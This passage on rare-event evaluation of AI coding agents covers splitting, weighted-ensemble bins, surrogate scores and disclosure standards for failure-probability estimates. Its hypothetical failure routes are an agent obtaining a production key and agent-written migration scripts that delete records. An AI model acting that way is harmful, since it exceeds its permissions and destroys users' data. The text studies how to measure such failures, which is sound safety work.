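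For 1,000 trajectories, this gives the earlier bound of 0.003 on route B. A bound of 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 trajectories. That is roughly 50 times the number of simulation stretches in the whole worked run, and most of the run's stretches were shorter than a full trajectory. A bound of 10⁻⁶ takes three million trajectories.

The same calculation covers failures by every route together, including routes nobody has thought of, provided the failure test recognises those failures. If splitting gives an estimate of one in a million and 1,000 ordinary trajectories contain no failures, then failures by the routes that the score follows have a total probability of about one in a million, and all failures together have a probability below 0.003.

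A claim that the agent fails only once in a million trajectories thus depends on an argument that no other important route to failure exists. Knowledge of the system can sometimes provide that argument. For example, if the release process has no permission to delete records, route B as described can't happen. Without such a reason, the claim relies on the evaluator having thought of every important route.

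Direct sampling is also useful when rare-event methods for language models are available. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) call it the only directly comparable method for estimating the probability of rare completions. They study a model with eight million parameters, which is small enough for them to generate millions of samples. For direct sampling they use Wilson intervals, which are standard for proportions and still work when the count is zero. For 1,000 trajectories without a failure, the Wilson interval's upper end is 0.0038, slightly above 3/n because the interval is two-sided.

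Bootstrap resampling, which Dorman and colleagues use for their biased samples, can't replace a reserve of unsplit runs. If none of 20 splitting runs contains a route B failure, no resample of those runs will contain one either.

Some algorithms already produce ordinary trajectories. In a fixed-level run, the evaluator can get one from each start by following one randomly chosen copy at each level. The adaptive algorithm produces them at the beginning, when it runs its whole population to the end. A weighted ensemble drops some prefixes before they finish, so it needs a separate reserve of ordinary trajectories.

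Setting aside 20 percent of the budget raises the error of the splitting estimate by about 12 percent, from 23 to 26 percent in the worked example. The reserve can also reveal software mistakes. Of 1,000 uninterrupted trajectories, about 100 should reach level 1 and about ten level 2. If far more or fewer reach level 2 than the splitting run predicts, the copies may not be continuing as the original agent would.

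### Bins with more than one dimension

Once a check has exposed route B, the evaluator can score each prefix's progress on each route separately and bin prefixes by their pair of scores. An agent with a production key and an agent with a harmful script then fall into different bins. *Simulating rare events using a Weighted Ensemble-based string method* (2012) notes that weighted ensemble bins can have any number of dimensions, and that the coordinates need only distinguish the starting state from the target.

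*Steady-state simulations using weighted ensemble path sampling* (2009) compares one-dimensional and two-dimensional bins on landscapes with two separate channels. The one-dimensional bins grouped well-separated valleys together, and a trajectory might need a long time to cross between them within its bin. Each two-dimensional bin held one valley. Grouping separate routes in one bin could be worse for agents, because a trajectory in which the agent has written a harmful script may never turn into one in which it has found a key.

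Using pairs of scores leaves fewer prefixes in each bin. Route A has six possible scores before failure and route B has four, so the pairs form up to 24 bins instead of six. If all of them are occupied, 1,200 prefixes give 50 per bin instead of 200, which doubles the sampling error within a bin. A third route with four scores would make 96 bins, with about 12 prefixes each. In practice many combinations will be empty and use none of the 1,200 prefixes.

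Researchers in molecular simulation have ways to limit this growth. *Augmenting Human Expertise in Weighted Ensemble Simulations* (2024) describes a method for learning a chain of bins along a one-dimensional path through a space with several coordinates. The number of bins then depends on the length of the path rather than the number of combinations of coordinates. But a single path could again favour one route, so an agent with two known routes would probably need two paths.

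### Separate ladders for separate routes

The evaluator can also run a separate ladder for each route and add the results:

P(failure) = P(route A) + P(route B) + P(other).

This works only if every failure belongs to exactly one group. If an agent steals a key and also writes a harmful script, adding the totals from two ladders would count that failure twice. A fixed rule for assigning failures to groups prevents this. For example, a failure could belong to route A if the agent's own session deleted the data, to route B if the release process did, and to "other" in every remaining case.

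Bréhier and colleagues used a rule of this kind, assigning a path to the upper channel if it first crossed the middle line above a height of 0.5 and to the lower channel otherwise. The estimate for each channel is unbiased with any score, so each ladder needs to be efficient only for its own route. If both ladders also produce "other" failures, the evaluator should average the two estimates for those failures instead of adding them.

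In the version of route B where one trajectory in 2,000 contains a harmful script, each such script has a 0.02 chance of deleting the data. A ladder with 20,000 starts produces about ten of these scripts. Continuing 500 copies of each takes another 5,000 stretches and produces about 100 failures. The relative variance is about 1/10 for the scripts and 1/100 for the failures, which together give an error of 33 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 900,000 trajectories to match that error.

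Most of the remaining error comes from the small number of distinct scripts, so the evaluator needs either more starts or an earlier sign that a trajectory is likely to produce such a script.

Because the ladders use independent runs, the variances of their estimates add. In absolute terms, a 23 percent error on route A is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, while a 33 percent error on route B is 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. Route A therefore contributes less than 1 percent of the total variance, so nearly all of any extra computation should go to route B.

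### Survival floors and diversity bins

Those repairs help only with routes the evaluator has identified. A survival floor also protects unknown routes by giving every low-scoring prefix a minimum chance of staying in the run. The table uses the late-scoring version of route B again, with 1,000 starts and two checkpoints before the score rises. We assume that the algorithm then makes enough copies of any surviving script to accurately measure its chance of deleting data.

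| Survival chance at each checkpoint | Runs that keep a harmful script | What one script adds to the estimate | Relative variance for route B | Stretches simulated up to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.002 | 200 | 1,110 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.00008 | 8 | 1,750 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.00002 | 2 | 3,000 |

Raising the survival chance from 0.1 to 0.5 takes 58 percent more simulation in this stage and cuts the variance to 1/25 of its earlier value. The extra simulation goes almost entirely to harmless trajectories, so it would be wasted in a run with only route A.

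Even with a floor on the survival chance at each checkpoint, the chance of surviving a whole trajectory can be too low. With 20 checkpoints and a survival chance of 0.5 at each, a low-scoring prefix has about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting to the end. The evaluator can instead cap the weight by no longer removing a prefix at random once its weight reaches ten times its starting value. In the example, this cap would keep the relative variance for route B at 20 or below.

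The rule that every occupied bin keeps at least one prefix is much weaker than a floor of this kind. If a bin has 990 equally weighted prefixes and one place, each prefix has about a 0.1 percent chance of surviving. The large-sample variance formula of Liu and colleagues relies on the stronger assumption that every occupied bin keeps a fixed share of the places as the population grows.

Diversity bins divide the low-scoring prefixes by what the agent is doing and reserve some places for each activity. The evaluator could group prefixes by the tools the agent has used, the kind of file it is editing, or similarity in a model's activations. Liu and colleagues mention similar work on protein folding that resamples clusters of trajectories without predefined bins.

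These bins help most if the algorithm copies trajectories before they become dangerous. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prefixes are about to write migration scripts, and one script in 40 will be harmful. Without extra copies, the run produces 0.5 harmful scripts on average. If a diversity bin gives this group 100 places, the average rises to 2.5, and the relative variance of the number of harmful scripts, after correcting for the copies, falls from 2.0 to about 0.44. The 80 extra places are taken from other activities. If the algorithm makes the copies only after the agent has written its scripts, it mostly duplicates existing scripts, which still include too few harmful ones, 0.5 on average.

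### Refitting the score and starting again

When a check finds a new kind of failure, the evaluator can add it to the milestones, the judge's rubric or the training data. Bréhier and colleagues suggest repeating this to bring the score closer to h with each run, but they left the method to future work. These updates can't account for routes to failure that no check has found.

Changing the score during a run can also be valid. Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman (2008) show in *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact* that the method stays exact when its bins change during a run. Their result covers processes whose future depends on their history, as an agent's does. In one of their numerical examples, the bins adapt until the simulation reaches the target state.

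Reusing the trajectories that prompted a change to the score can bias the estimate. Suppose an evaluator adds an unsplit reserve to the final estimate only when it contains a failure. The estimate will then be too high on average, because reserves without failures are left out. As with a learned twist, only samples drawn after the last refit should count, though the earlier ones still use part of the computing budget. If finding failures and refitting take half the budget, the final error is 41 percent larger than if the whole budget had gone to sampling with the new score.

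### Surrogate scores with error bounds

In some engineering problems, a mathematical bound limits how wrong a score can be. Cérou, Héas and Rousset (2023), in *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting*, consider systems whose true score takes an expensive calculation, such as solving a physical equation. They replace it with a cheap approximation, or surrogate, and require a bound that holds for every input x:

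|S(x) − S*(x)| ≤ E(x),

where S is the surrogate score, S* is the true score and E is the known error bound.

Suppose an input counts as a failure when its true score exceeds 100, and the surrogate is never wrong by more than 8. Every failure must then have a surrogate score above 92, so keeping only the inputs above that cutoff excludes no failures. If inputs with surrogate scores above 92 have a total probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and 20 of 400 random draws from them are failures, the estimated failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.05, or 10⁻⁶. The 400 draws contribute an error of about 22 percent, and the compute-intensive true score is calculated only 400 times.

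The method of Cérou and colleagues builds the surrogate as it goes. Splitting raises the surrogate level l until

ln [P(S > l) / P(S − E > l)]

reaches a set limit. The numerator is the probability of the region that the surrogate selects, and the denominator is the probability of the part that certainly exceeds the level even if the surrogate is as wrong as the bound allows. A large ratio means that the surrogate is too uncertain to go higher. The algorithm then runs the expensive calculation on an input from the selected region, refits the surrogate and continues. The level must also stay low enough for the selected region to contain every input that could be a failure within the error bound.

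Early draws favour inputs with large error bounds, because these improve the surrogate most. This preference ends once the draws have included a set number of true failures. Only later draws count towards the estimate, and the true score determines which of them are failures. Cérou and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the algorithm samples exactly from the selected regions. In practice, adaptive splitting samples them approximately, which adds a small bias inversely proportional to the population size. Using the surrogate alone to identify failures can give a highly biased estimate, even as the surrogate converges to the true score everywhere.

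The guarantee depends on the error bound holding for every input. If the surrogate gives 80 to a failure whose true score is 105, a level of 92 excludes it, and drawing more samples won't recover it. The practical algorithm also checks its conditions on a finite sample, which may miss a small region where they fail.

No comparable bound exists for a judge or a learned score applied to agent transcripts. Such a score can have an average error of 1 percent and still be wrong about every harmful migration script. The method also works with complete inputs and a measurable severity, whereas a progress score must predict how an unfinished trajectory will end. An evaluator can still divide the work in the same way, using a judge that needs little compute to guide the selection and a reliable failure test to check fresh samples.

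### What a report should disclose

A reader needs more than one number and an error bar to judge a splitting estimate. The table uses invented results to show the minimum that a report on the coding agent might include.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure test | Unauthorised loss of records, from a comparison of the database before and after |
| Scores | The access ladder and a score for both routes, with rubrics or code; one judge dropped after trial runs |
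| Levels and copying | Five levels with ten copies each for the ladder; bins, survival floor and weight cap for the other score |
| Runs and zero estimates | 20 runs with the ladder and 10 with the other score; no zeros |
| Spread across runs | 23% for the ladder, 30% for the other score |
| Estimate from each score | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Routes found | Route A with both scores, route B only with the second |
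| Unsplit reserve | 20,000 trajectories, no failures, upper bound 0.00015 |

The average has to include estimates of zero and very high estimates. In the toxic-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, averaging only the nonzero estimates from random bins would give about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, almost 20 times the reference value.

Evaluators should report the result from every score that guided a full set of runs, including scores they later rejected. Otherwise, they could try five scores and publish only the lowest estimate. They should also count the computation used for training, trial runs and refitting, and state whether they drew the final samples after the last change to the score.

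For each route, the report should give the total weight of its failures, the number of runs in which it appeared and the number of independent starting trajectories that led to it. Publishing a transcript from each route would let other evaluators test their own scores on it.
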